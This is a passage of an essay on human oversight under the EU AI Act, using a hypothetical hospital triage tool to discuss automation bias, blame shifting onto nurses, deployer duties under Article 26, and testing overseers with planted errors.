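Critics worry that oversight rules can shift blame to people who could not in practice have corrected the system. Suppose the tool assigns level 4 to a woman whose heart attack causes unusual symptoms. A nurse with 20 people waiting accepts the level after 40 seconds, and the woman dies. The supplier can point to its override button and its warning about automation bias, and the hospital to the nurse's training and a policy that gives nurses the final say. The nurse is then in a "moral crumple zone", because the documents that show compliance make the nurse look like the only one who failed.

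*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the law divides responsibility. A nurse may accept the AI's triage level both because the supplier made accepting quicker than overriding and because the hospital had too few staff on duty. Each organisation can then blame the other, while the nurse controls neither the software's design nor the staffing.

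The AI Act places these duties on designers and employers, not on individual nurses. The supplier must make effective oversight possible, and the hospital must give overseers training, support and authority. A regulator could therefore ask the hospital what support the nurse had during those 40 seconds. Agent Liability EU's *100 days to August 2* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also states that an organisation can't pass its main duties to the supplier by contract.

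This is a good answer to the charge that the Act itself blames nurses. It protects them less outside the Act, where the hospital may still discipline the nurse and the family may still sue under national law. Article 26 also sets no minimum staffing level or time per patient, so "necessary support" could mean very little in a crowded department.

Testing would make the reply more convincing. If trained nurses with a normal workload catch only one in five planted errors, missing a real one is hardly a personal failure, and the hospital knows this before a patient dies. If they catch 19 in 20, it is fairer to ask why a particular nurse missed an error, though the reason may still be that the department was unusually busy.

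The hospital can arrange such a test before the law requires one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts are likely to settle whether human backup for an AI system is real. When it buys the tool, the hospital could require the supplier to provide a version in which errors can be planted and to repeat the test after major updates. It could also share the results with staff representatives, who could then negotiate over staffing and how the hospital treats nurses who miss an error.
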